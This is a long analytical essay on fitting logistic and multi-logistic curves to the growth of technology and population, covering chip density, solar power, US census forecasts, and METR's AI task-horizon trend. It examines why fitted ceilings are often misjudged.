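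Analysts use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the parameters are. They draw at random from the residuals, add the draws to the fitted curve to make an artificial series, and fit the model again. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates for a parameter form its interval. Random drawing breaks up runs of errors in the same direction, so if the real series has such runs, the intervals come out too narrow. Every repetition also fits the same number of waves, so the interval for a wave's midpoint shows how precisely the data determine it, assuming that the wave exists.

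Finally, the analyst can turn each wave into a straight line. To do this, the analyst subtracts all the other waves from the data, divides what remains by the wave's ceiling, and applies the Fisher–Pry transform. In the English example, the total for 1850 is 16.9 million. Subtracting 5.0 million leaves 11.9 million, which is 24.8% of the 48 million ceiling, and the logarithm of 0.248/0.752 is −1.11. The same steps for 1900 give 0.21, a rise of 1.32 in 50 years, which recovers the growth rate of 0.026 a year.

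These plots depend on the curves the analyst has subtracted. If the medieval ceiling was really 5.5 million, the industrial wave contributes 0.6 million in 1750 instead of 1.1 million, and its point on the plot shifts by the equivalent of 24 years of growth. The early points of a later wave, which show when it began, are the most sensitive to an error in the curve fitted to the previous wave.

A newer procedure finds the waves one at a time. *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics. Cross country compartison* (2024) takes differences of the series and compares them with wavelets of many widths and positions. These wavelets are short wave-like patterns, derived here from the logistic curve. The best match gives the midpoint and speed of the strongest wave, from which the analyst calculates the ceiling. The analyst then subtracts that wave and searches the remainder for the next. This avoids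 guessing starting values and can reveal a weak wave hidden by a strong one. However, any error in estimating the strongest wave passes into the remainder, where it may look like another wave.

Loglet analysis is also used outside technology. *Reproducing country-wide COVID-19 dynamics can require the usage of a set* used Loglet Lab 4 to explore whether a country's case count could be the sum of separate outbreaks in different groups of people. *Bi-logistic model for disease dynamics caused by Mycobacterium tuberculosis in Russia* split Russia's cumulative tuberculosis incidence into two waves, with midpoints in 1981 and 2004 and ceilings of 525 and 2,480 cases per 100,000 people. The paper compared a change in the prevailing bacterial strains to one product model replacing another. Its fit also used a base of −190 cases, which improves the curve but cannot be an actual number of patients.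 Loglet Lab is now an online tool that also offers other S-shaped curves, according to *Estimation of cumulative amplitude distributions of miniature postsynaptic currents*, which applied it to signals between nerve cells.

### Two waves or six in the density of chips

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every one to two years, is usually drawn as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, asked whether a series of logistic waves would describe the history better. Manufacturers had added transistors partly by making chips bigger, with chip area doubling every 8.3 years. Burg and Ausubel therefore used the number of transistors per square millimetre, which reflects miniaturisation alone.

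The data run from 1959 to 2013 and cover early circuits by Fairchild Semiconductor and later processors by Intel. To trace the highest density the manufacturers could reach, Burg and Ausubel kept only the densest product of each year, which leaves at most 55 points. They fitted three models and compared them by AICc, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

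| Model | Parameters | Root-mean-square error | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth with one change of rate | 4 or 5 | 0.071 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | 6 | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 18 | 0.008 | −46 |

In the exponential model, density doubles every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that. Its residuals are far from random, and every observation since 1999 lies well above the line. The two logistic waves have midpoints in 1979 and 2008, and each has a characteristic time of 9.5 years, which corresponds to a growth rate of 0.46 a year. At the start of either wave, density therefore doubles about every 18 months, the pace most people associate with Moore's law.

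The ceilings in the paper are logarithms to base 10, which makes the waves easy to misread. The equation is a sum of logistic curves for density itself, not for its logarithm. Burg and Ausubel took logarithms of the data to even out the size of the errors during the fit. Their parameters support this reading. The later wave levels off at 7.0, or 10 million transistors per square millimetre, and reaches its midpoint of 5 million in 2008. If the S-curve described the logarithm, density in 2008 would have been halfway between 3.5 and 7.0, which is 5.25, or about 180,000. Intel's first Core i7, released that year, had 731 million transistors on 263 square millimetres, or 2.8 million per square millimetre, which is much closer to 5 million than to 180,000.

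"Saturation" therefore has an unusual meaning here. Burg and Ausubel write that the earlier wave saturated at about half the final level, which is true of the logarithms, 3.5 and 7.0. In transistors, the earlier ceiling is roughly 3,000 per square millimetre, about 1/3,000 of the later one. On an ordinary scale the earlier wave would be invisible, and a least-squares fit would not have detected it. The flattening in the 1980s was a slowdown in percentage growth. By about 1990 the later wave, still at only 0.03% of its own ceiling, had grown as large as the whole of the earlier one, and rapid growth resumed about 17 years before the later midpoint.

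Three of the printed ceilings lie outside their intervals. In the two-wave model, the first ceiling is printed as 3.0 with an interval of 3.45 to 3.50, and only a value near 3.5 agrees with the statement that it is half of 7.0. In the six-wave model, the fifth ceiling is printed as 5.83 with an interval of 5.7 to 5.8, and the sixth as 9.95 with an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The 9.95 is almost certainly a misprint, because it would mean almost 9 billion transistors per square millimetre, about 900 times the final level of the two-wave model fitted to the same data. The middle of the interval is the safer value in all three cases, so the table below uses 5.75 and 6.95 for the last two waves of the six-wave model.

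| Wave | Midpoint | From 10% to 90% | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Technology that Burg and Ausubel link to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 1963–1969 | 18 | Planar transistor, 1959 |
| B | 1972 | 1969–1975 | 350 | Metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor, 1964 |
| C | 1980 | 1976–1984 | 2,800 | Silicon gates, in Intel processors from 1971 |
| D | 1991 | 1988–1994 | 31,000 | None named for this wave |
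| E | 1999 | 1997–2001 | 560,000 | Intel's 80486 processor, 1989 |
| F | 2008 | 2003–2013 | 8.9 million | Deep-ultraviolet lithography, in all processors since 1998 |

### How much the extra waves explain

Burg and Ausubel settled on six waves by examining the same data they then fitted. They wrote an algorithm to find stretches where the slope exceeded 0.35 a year and the curve then flattened for several years, and checked the result against the smoothed second derivative and a separate peak-finding program. These steps supplied the starting values for the fit. They fitted the waves with a genetic algorithm, which generates many random sets of parameters, keeps those that fit best, and searches again near them.

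The usual formula for the score, for a model with k parameters and n observations, is

AICc = n ln(mean squared error) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With 55 observations, the two penalty terms add up to 13.75 for two waves (six parameters) and 55 for six waves (eighteen parameters). The four extra waves therefore raise the penalty by about 41 points, and they must cut the mean squared error by more than half to offset this. If some years had no usable product, there are fewer observations and the penalty is larger. With 30 observations, it would be 98 points for eighteen parameters.

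A lead of six points is conventionally read to mean that the six-wave model is about twenty times as well supported as the two-wave model. The published figures do not justify that much precision, because a reader cannot reproduce the margins from them. Using the paper's errors and 55 observations in the formula would give the six-wave model a lead of nearly 120 points instead of six, and the two-wave model would beat the exponential model by almost 80 points instead of 14. The models rank in the same order either way.

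The formula also treats each year's error as independent and counts only the parameters in the final fit, without a penalty for the search that settled on six waves. Burg and Ausubel acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but answer that the six-wave model reduces the error variance by an order of magnitude and that estimating midpoints and characteristic times directly from the data minimises the problem. The second argument is weak, because a value read off the data uses information just as a fitted one does. With six waves, there are about nine observations per wave to determine three parameters.

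The steps may well be real. Burg and Ausubel suggest an economic reason, which is that a company needs to earn money from an established manufacturing process before it pays for the next. But a series built from the best product of each year, mostly from a single company, will tend to rise in steps whenever that company introduces its processes in generations. A sum of logistic waves describes steps on a logarithmic scale well, and the only alternative tested was an exponential curve with a single bend. The scores show that this alternative fits badly, but they are much weaker evidence that each step is logistic.

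The waves and inventions match less closely than the list of names suggests. The planar transistor came four years before wave A reached 10% of its ceiling, and the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor came five years before wave B did. The 80486 appeared in 1989, at the start of wave D, but Burg and Ausubel assign it to wave E, which reached 10% only around 1997. It is also a product, not a manufacturing technique. They mention a denser type of transistor that Intel used in its 8086 processor of 1978 but assign it to no wave, although its date falls in the middle of wave C. Deep-ultraviolet lithography was in use throughout most of wave E, but they link it to wave F. The semiconductor industry produced important inventions every few years, so an analyst who allows a lag of zero to eight years will find a candidate for almost any wave. A stronger test would be to choose the inventions first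 and predict the dates of the waves from them.

Burg and Ausubel qualify the links for waves B and F with "perhaps". They also say that such models "do not attempt to explain the underlying mechanisms" of technological progress, though the models can give insight into it. The fit supports this more modest statement, but in their abstract they go further and present the six waves as accounting for the processes that drive advances in manufacturing.

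To look ahead, they fitted one more logistic curve through the midpoints of the six waves and called it a "hyperlogistic". It suggests that density may stop rising after one or possibly two more waves. They describe this as a speculative leap, and it has very little support, because the curve's three parameters are fitted to only six points, each an estimate from an earlier fit. Marchetti and colleagues had done the same with their four waves of American population growth. Their "superlogistic" levelled off at around 390 million people in about 2100, a figure they found plausible, though they called the exercise "acrobatic".

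## Why a fit to an unfinished curve misjudges the ceiling

The last wave in a multi-logistic fit is usually still under way, so forecasters have to estimate its ceiling from data that may stop well before its midpoint. They face the same problem with a single unfinished curve, because early data constrain the growth rate far more than the ceiling.

### Two ceilings with the same past

Suppose two technologies are both at 5 units today and have the same growth parameter r, 0.30 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 units and the other a ceiling of 1,000. The logistic equation gives a current growth rate of r(1 − 0.05), or 28.5% a year, for the first and r(1 − 0.005), or 29.9%, for the second. The first rate is only about 4.5% lower, a difference that ordinary noise in annual figures easily hides.

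| Year | Level with a ceiling of 100 | Level with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| 0 (today) | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 19 | 22 |
| 10 | 51 | 92 |
| 20 | 96 | 670 |

The forecaster doesn't know r either, which makes the two cases even harder to separate. If the second technology, whose ceiling is ten times as high, has a growth rate of 0.296 instead of 0.300, the two histories stay within 2% of each other throughout the past ten years.

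Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, mapped this trade-off by plotting the fitting error for many combinations of ceiling and midpoint. With only early data, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. As they added data, the range narrowed to a long trench in the error plot, then to a single clear minimum. They also cite an analysis showing that the data depend heavily on the growth rate and hardly at all on the ceiling before the midpoint, and that the reverse is true after it. When they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real midpoint arrived.

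All this assumes that the forecaster knows how growth slows. If it slows in some other way, early data may contain no information about the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a technology that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Data from below that level, even if unlimited and perfectly accurate, would fit every higher ceiling equally well. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, an earlier essay on the same problem, suggests that this could happen if the first buyers behave differently from the majority, because their purchases would then reveal little about when the majority will stop buying.

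The essay recommends looking for the ceiling outside the series, for instance in the number of people a disease could infect or the 100% limit on a market share.

### Early estimates of the error

To measure the effect of noise, Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted logistic curves to about 35,000 simulated series. They published tables of the likely error in each parameter, given the noise and the portion of the curve that the data covered. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, restates their rule of thumb that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by about 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence.

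This is reassuring only for a forecaster whose data already reach the midpoint. The simulated series were also generated from logistic curves, so the tables leave out the risk that the real curve has another shape. That risk is hard to remove by comparing how well different curves fit the data. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, simulated series from known models and found that goodness of fit was a poor guide to which model had produced them.

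Modis also warned that fits tend to put the ceiling too low. In his experience of many thousands of fits, the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low as it is allowed" by the constraints of the procedure, and noisier data make this worse. He recommended fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. This moves the estimate in the right direction, but the procedure gives no way to tell how far to move it.

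Marketing researchers found a similar pattern in the Bass model, which extends the logistic curve to include buyers who adopt without imitating anyone. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) note in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. The estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as later observations are added.

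Analysts may underestimate ceilings partly because of which fits they accept. A few low values at the end of a series look like the start of saturation, so the fitted ceiling is just above the data. If those values are high instead, the fit gives an enormous ceiling or none at all, and an analyst is likely to dismiss it as a failure.

### Wagenvoort's simulations

The most detailed recent study is Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). He generated artificial histories of 50 annual observations from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 and a growth rate of 0.3. He added random noise to the logarithm of the Fisher–Pry transform, which produces errors of about 10% in the level when the curve is at 10% of its ceiling. He then cut the histories off at points between 1% and 95% of the ceiling and fitted 10,000 histories at each cut-off.

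He compared two ways of fitting the curve. The first applies the transform with different ceilings and keeps the ceiling that brings the points closest to a straight line. The second applies ordinary least squares to the untransformed levels. The table gives the estimated ceilings as multiples of the true one when the data stop at 5% of the true ceiling. Its last row shows the effect of a correction Wagenvoort devised.

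| Method | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the transform | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Least squares on levels | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Straight line, after correction | about 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

With the straight-line method, the typical fit also put the midpoint seven years ahead when it was ten years ahead. The forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then fell behind. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right at every stage. Ceiling estimates stayed too low until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve, although in some variants of the simulation this error disappeared at 25% or earlier. Adding earlier data helped little, because even 100 observations ending at 5% of the ceiling contain almost no information about how growth slows.

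Least squares on levels gave a less biased median, but its estimates varied widely. The median forecast was still too low, while the mean was far too high because a few fits produced extremely high ceilings. Whether such a method is pessimistic or optimistic therefore depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

The straight-line estimates, by contrast, look suspiciously close together. At 5% of the ceiling, a logistic curve is only about 5% below its initial exponential, while each observation has an error of about 10%. An exponential with no ceiling should therefore often fit at least as well as the true curve, and many estimates should reach the search limit, which Wagenvoort set at 100 times the true ceiling. Yet he reports that the estimates never exceeded twice the true value. The search probably stopped too soon, on the flat part of the error surface. If so, some of the bias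 comes from the software's starting point, and other programs would give different figures.

Wagenvoort found that the median estimated ceiling was too low with three kinds of noise: noise in the transform, errors of constant absolute size, and errors proportional to the level. He concludes that the bias comes from the geometry of the S-curve. With proportional errors of about 10%, however, the estimates were almost unbiased even early on, and he raised the errors to about 28% to make the effect visible. The bias is thus common in noisy data, but its size depends on the noise and the fitting method.

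### Correcting the estimate

Wagenvoort's correction uses a parametric bootstrap, which creates artificial series from a fitted model instead of reshuffling the residuals. The correction relies on the growth rate and the noise being easier to estimate than the ceiling.

1. **Fit the real series.** Record its growth rate, noise, ceiling and midpoint.
2. **Simulate.** Generate many series with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling, and cut them off at various stages.
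3. **Measure the bias.** Fit each artificial series in the same way and divide the estimated ceiling by the known one.
4. **Match.** Find the stage at which the artificial series appear, on average, to be as far from their midpoint as the real series does.
5. **Correct.** Divide the real series' estimated ceiling by the average ratio at that stage, then estimate the growth rate and midpoint again.

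For instance, if the first fit gives a ceiling of 40, and fits to the matching simulations give only 0.4 of the known ceilings, the corrected ceiling is 40 / 0.4 = 100.

The procedure works only if the noise scales with the curve. If the errors had a constant absolute size, a simulation would need the right ratio of noise to ceiling, which the analyst can't set without already knowing the ceiling. Doubling the noise in the main simulation also weakened the correction. With data covering 1 to 5% of the curve, the median corrected ceiling was still only 30 to 80% of the true one. Even the good results in the table deserve some caution, because shifting the estimates adds no information to the data.

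Wagenvoort applied the method to solar power and electric cars. His corrected forecast has solar capacity growing about 30% a year, from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to 9,035 in 2030, compared with 6,699 in a net-zero scenario from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electric cars rise from about 20% of new sales to about 70%, compared with 65% in the IEA scenario, and from about 5% of all cars on the road to more than 25%.

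The solar series was about five times as noisy as the main simulation. The car series was about four times as noisy and had only 15 observations. The method had already weakened at twice the simulation's original noise. Wagenvoort presents the figures as illustrations, and they are best read as showing how much a forecast can change when the analyst allows for a low ceiling estimate.

### What lopsided growth does to a symmetric fit

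The best-known alternative to the symmetric logistic curve is the Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825:

N(t) = K exp(−e^(−b(t − t₀)))

The Gompertz curve's proportional growth rate falls exponentially from the start, at the rate b, so the curve never has a phase of steady exponential growth. Its absolute growth peaks at time t₀, when the curve is at about 37% of the ceiling, and it then levels off slowly.

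The Bertalanffy–Richards curve, or Richards curve for short, covers a whole family of shapes. It adds an exponent, β, to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN[1 − (N/K)^β]

With β = 1 this is the logistic equation. If β is below 1, growth begins to slow earlier and is fastest before the curve reaches half its ceiling (at 46% for β = 2/3, for example). Growth stays close to exponential for longer when β is above 1, then stops more abruptly. The Gompertz curve is the limit as β approaches zero, if r rises in proportion to 1/β.

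A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to lopsided growth misjudges the ceiling even when the data contain no noise. Suppose the true ceiling is 100, and she chooses the logistic curve that exactly matches today's proportional growth rate and how quickly that rate is falling as the level rises. The implied ceilings are as follows.

| Level today | Ceiling inferred if the true β is 2/3 | Ceiling inferred if the true β is 2 |
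|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 82 | 213 |
| 50 | 94 | 125 |

When β is 2/3, growth has slowed by 14% at a level of 5, while a logistic curve with the same ceiling would have slowed by only 5%. The forecaster mistakes this early slowdown for a nearby ceiling, and when the series later rises above the forecast, the growth can look like a second wave. When β is 2, hardly any slowdown is visible yet, so the inferred ceiling is ten times too high. Fits to the whole series also use earlier years, where the mismatch is greater. A symmetric fit can therefore put the ceiling too low or too high, depending on which way the growth curves of real technologies are skewed.

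### 120 finished histories

Wagenvoort and three co-authors collected 1,362 time series and selected 120 technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings. The sample includes canals, mobile phones and medieval monasteries, which they count as a technology of organisation. They gave each technology its own ceiling, growth rate and timing, and compared the rescaled curves. A single Richards curve with β = 2/3 explained 93% of the variance.

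As with Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions, much of that agreement comes from the rescaling. Logistic curves fitted the original series almost equally well, and the Gompertz curve only slightly worse, with a median adjusted R² of 0.91. (R² is the fraction of the variance that a curve explains.)

The thesis overstates the evidence for a common asymmetry when its abstract calls diffusion "systematically asymmetric". When the researchers estimated β separately for each technology, the median was 1.28, and just over half the curves leaned the opposite way from a curve with β = 2/3. They argue that these estimates are biased upwards, but in their simulations the bias is mainly in the mean, which a few extreme values inflate. Series generated with β = 2/3 gave a mean estimate of 8.6 but a median of only 0.72.

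Other tests gave different values. A value near 0.35 best reproduced the decline in growth rates, while 2/3 best matched the estimates of β once the researchers excluded the largest ones. They chose 2/3 as a "pragmatic compromise". It may be a sensible setting for forecasts, but the data do not establish it as a law. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) treats S-curves as empirical regularities rather than universal laws, a more cautious view than the universality Wagenvoort and his co-authors propose.

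Backtests are a more useful comparison because they hide the later part of each history and test how well a model forecasts it. These backtests used Bayesian forecasts, which start with a range of plausible parameter values, give more weight to those that fit the data, and project them all forward. For the 68 technologies with at least five observations by the time they reached 5% of their ceilings, the Richards curve had a smaller median error than the logistic at every horizon, and it was much better than the Gompertz curve for forecasts beyond half the ceiling. Gompertz forecasts were slightly better over short horizons but generally too low.

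According to the thesis, forecasts with β = 1, the logistic curve, were similar to those with β = 2/3 but slightly worse, while values of 1/3 and 1.5 were significantly worse. Avoiding strong asymmetry in either direction seems to matter more than choosing exactly 2/3.

When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median forecast error was within a factor of two, even decades ahead, but half the errors were larger than the median. Data that early show little about the ceiling, so the Bayesian method borrows information from other technologies. The researchers could identify the 5% point only in hindsight, and they chose β and some other settings using the same 120 histories. Above all, their sample contains only technologies that completed an S-curve, and every model they tested has a single wave. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't apply to a series that flattens and then rises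 again.

### What a range adds to a forecast

For solar power, the method gives a median forecast of about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year in 2050, with a 90% interval of 13 to 470. The low end is about seven times the 1.9 PWh that solar panels generated in 2024, and the high end is about 15 times the 31 PWh of electricity that the whole world generated that year.

The interval is so wide because solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, so the estimate for wind is 12 to 63% of its ceiling, and the forecast for 2050 is much narrower, at 4 to 17 PWh. Fitting a single curve to each source would not have shown this difference in uncertainty.

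Probabilistic forecasts can also be checked, because about 90% of outcomes should fall inside well-calibrated 90% intervals. In the backtests the intervals were somewhat too narrow, so the researchers widened them by an amount estimated from the 120 technologies. Leaving out any one technology hardly changed that amount.

Forecasters can also ask what ceiling a plan requires. The IEA's net-zero pathway has solar capacity reaching 24.2 terawatts in 2050. According to the thesis, solar is likely to reach the pathway's milestones early if its ceiling is above 25 terawatts and unlikely to reach them on time if it is lower.

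The resulting interval may be too broad to act on. A grid planner can do little with one whose top is 36 times its bottom. The probabilities also depend on the model's assumptions. The model leaves out costs, competition between energy sources and how much electricity people could use. It also keeps the ceiling constant, although world energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1960. The 470 PWh at the top of the interval is nearly six times all the useful energy the world consumes today (the energy left after losses in engines, boilers and the like). It is that high because the solar series does little to narrow the range of possible ceilings, and it is not an estimate of how much electricity people would want.

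The upper limit of the interval is also the least stable part of the forecast. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a later working-paper version of the same study, puts the median at about 85 PWh and the interval at 18 to 290 PWh. The median is about 6% higher than in the earlier version, while the upper limit is almost 40% lower.

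## Forecasts that failed, and the reasons

Even when growth is logistic, its ceiling is uncertain while the series is unfinished. The conditions behind a curve may also change after forecasters fit it. The timing of an error helps to show which problem caused it. A forecast with a badly estimated ceiling usually goes wrong soon after the last observation, whereas a sound fit may hold for decades before the series departs from it.

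### The population of the United States

Pearl and Reed fitted their 1920 curve to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, restated it, with population in millions, as

N(t) = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32e^(−0.0313(t − 1780)))

The ceiling is 197 million, the midpoint falls in 1914 and the characteristic time is 140 years. The curve passes exactly through the counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910. Three equally spaced observations, N₀, N₁ and N₂, are enough to fix a logistic curve, and they give its ceiling directly:

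K = N₁(N₀N₁ + N₁N₂ − 2N₀N₂) / (N₁² − N₀N₂)

With the counts of 3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million, the formula gives a ceiling of 197.27 million. A 2% error in the last count, from 1910, would have made little difference. The ceiling would have been 186 million if the count had been lower and 210 million if it had been higher. The data also covered almost half the curve, so Pearl and Reed were in a good position for forecasters working from an unfinished series.

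The table compares their forecast with the later censuses. It also includes a second curve, which Pearl, Reed and Kish fitted in 1940 to all the counts up to that year.

| Year | 1920 curve, millions | 1940 curve, millions | Census, millions | Error of the 1920 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | – | 105.7 | +1.6% |
| 1930 | 122.4 | – | 122.8 | −0.3% |
| 1940 | 136.3 | – | 131.4 | +3.7% |
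| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 150.7 | −1.3% |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 | −11% |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 | −17% |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 | −34% |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 331.4 | −43% |

(The counts from 1960 onwards include Alaska and Hawaii, which add less than 1%.)

In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and estimated that the population would level off at about 197 million. The curve's error stayed below 4% through the 1950 census but reached 11% in 1960, and the population passed the estimated ceiling in the late 1960s.

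The second curve failed sooner than the first. By 1940 the original forecast was almost 5 million too high, and Pearl and colleagues could not tell whether this was a passing fluctuation or a new trend. Their new fit, which included three more censuses, lowered the ceiling to 184 million and cut the typical error over the 16 censuses from 1.37 to 0.88 million. They declined to say which curve would forecast 1950 better and hoped to return to the question that year, but Pearl died days before the article appeared. The 1950 census came out 2 million above the old curve and 7 million above the new one. Low births during the Depression and immigration restrictions since the 1920s had slowed growth, and fitting a logistic curve to that slowdown made the population appear to be nearing its ceiling.

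The forecast failed because it assumed that the ceiling would stay fixed. Pearl and Reed had always said that a population keeps to its curve only if no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" occurs in the conditions of its growth. The post-war baby boom and the immigration reform of 1965 were hardly cataclysmic, but together with longer lives they raised the 2020 population well over 100 million above the forecast. The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because any miss can be taken as proof that conditions changed. It also doesn't help a forecaster, who has to decide in advance whether they will change.

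### Coal, oil, gas and nuclear power

Marchetti and Nakicenovic had good reason to trust their substitution curves, which had reproduced half a century of world energy shares from data for 1900 to 1920. Extended from the 1970s, the curves showed coal continuing its long decline, oil peaking and then declining, and natural gas becoming the leading source early in the twenty-first century.

In 2024, oil still supplied about a third of the world's commercial energy, coal somewhat more than a quarter, gas about a quarter and nuclear power about 5%, according to the Energy Institute's annual statistics. The forecasting error is largest for coal. Coal had about 45% of the world energy market (including firewood) in 1950 and about 25% in 1975. As a rough estimate, a Fisher–Pry line through those two shares falls to about 5% by 2024, a fifth of coal's actual share.

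Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed that nuclear power would have a 6% share in 2000, which was nearly right. If its share had kept growing after 2000 at the historical pace of new energy sources, it would have reached 16% by 2024, but it fell instead.

The Canadian energy scholar Vaclav Smil used these curves as a leading example in his case against long-range forecasting, notably in *Energy at the Crossroads* (2003). Marchetti had written as if the energy system followed its own schedule, which prices and policies could hardly change. Smil replied that prices and policies had moved the shares off their curves soon after Marchetti published them.

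The events of the 1970s support Smil. The slope in Peterka's derivation depends on the cost difference between two technologies, and a model with a fixed slope cannot account for sudden changes in that difference or for government intervention. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 changed the cost difference abruptly, and coal became attractive again for power stations. In 1978 the United States, fearing a gas shortage, restricted the use of gas in new power plants, and it kept the restriction until 1987.

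Coal's later recovery had another source, China's growth. Coal's world share is an average weighted by each country's energy use, so it can rise even while coal's share falls in every country. If one country uses 80 units of energy, 20% of it from coal, and another uses 20 units, 70% of it from coal, coal's combined share is 30%. If coal's share then falls by five percentage points in both countries while the second country's energy use triples, the combined share rises to about 36%. Something similar happened after 2000, when China was the fastest-growing large economy and one of the most dependent on coal.

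Marchetti answered that shocks push shares off their curves only temporarily, after which the market returns to trend. That fits the depression and the world wars reasonably well, but the present departure has lasted about half a century and shows no sign of ending. Nakicenovic, in later work with Arnulf Grübler and others at IIASA, accepted that substitution among the world's fuels had slowed markedly since the 1970s. On this view the model still describes earlier transitions, but it is of little use for forecasting because the slope can change without warning.

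### Wind and solar power

In *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (2017), Jan Petter Hansen, Patrick Narbel and Dag Aksnes fitted logistic curves to the world's wind and solar capacity. They concluded that exponential growth was already ending and that combined capacity would level off by about 2030, at less than 2 terawatts. In 2024, solar capacity alone reached 1.85 terawatts, and wind capacity was more than 1.1 terawatts.

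A logistic curve fitted to solar power capacity in the mid-2010s could set the ceiling too low. World capacity rose from roughly 70 to 100 gigawatts in 2012, a continuous growth rate of 36%, and from 175 to 225 gigawatts in 2015, a rate of 25%. In a logistic curve, the growth rate falls linearly as capacity rises. A line through these two points reaches zero growth at about 470 gigawatts, a level the world had passed by early 2019.

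The slowdown came from policy changes rather than saturation. European installations collapsed after Germany, Italy and Spain, which had led the early expansion, cut their subsidies. Meanwhile panels kept getting cheaper, and China and other countries began to build on a much larger scale. The assumption of a constant ceiling failed again, this time because solar power's relative advantage changed. At 2012 prices it might well have levelled off early, but each fall in price made it competitive in more places and for more uses.

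Critics often group this forecast with the International Energy Agency's low solar projections. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) similarly includes a well-known chart of those projections as the second example in a list of misjudged S-curves. He attributes the chart's "WEO" lines to a "World Energy Organization", but the letters stand for *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's annual report. Its projections are scenarios, in which the agency calculates how much capacity would follow from given policies and costs, without fitting a logistic curve or estimating a ceiling. Year after year, the main scenarios showed new installations staying roughly level while actual installations rose. The agency's assumptions about policy and cost were seriously wrong, but this is not evidence about logistic forecasting.

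### The length of tasks that AI systems can complete

The most recent of these forecasts concerns a measure of performance, the kind of series for which the logistic curve has the weakest justification. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks of a length at which the model succeeds on half of such tasks. It does not measure how long the model works.

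To find the horizon, METR fits the probability of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve too, but it runs over task length, and it says nothing about how h changes from one year to the next. For that, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. In a paper of March 2025 it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

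Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged this reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted one logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that had been at the frontier when released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint, or inflection, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit the fastest growth was already over.

The date depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised squared error in the horizons themselves, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137, so a 10% error on GPT-5 adds almost 1,200 times as much to the total as a 10% error on GPT-4. In effect, the last few models determine the curve, and their horizons rose in nearly a straight line between late 2024 and late 2025. The middle of a logistic curve looks straight,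 but so does a short piece of many other curves when the points are few and noisy.

Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They point out that the comparison is unfair, since each curve minimises a different error and they tested both on the data used to fit them. They also write that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But they make firmer claims in the abstract, where they say that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter horizons, and in the conclusion, where they describe progress as plateauing or possibly linear.

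The curve's midpoint implies a ceiling, though the paper does not highlight it. The curve reached half its ceiling in June 2025 and must have been higher by August, when GPT-5 appeared with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Since the curve follows the recent models closely, its ceiling cannot be much above four and a half hours.

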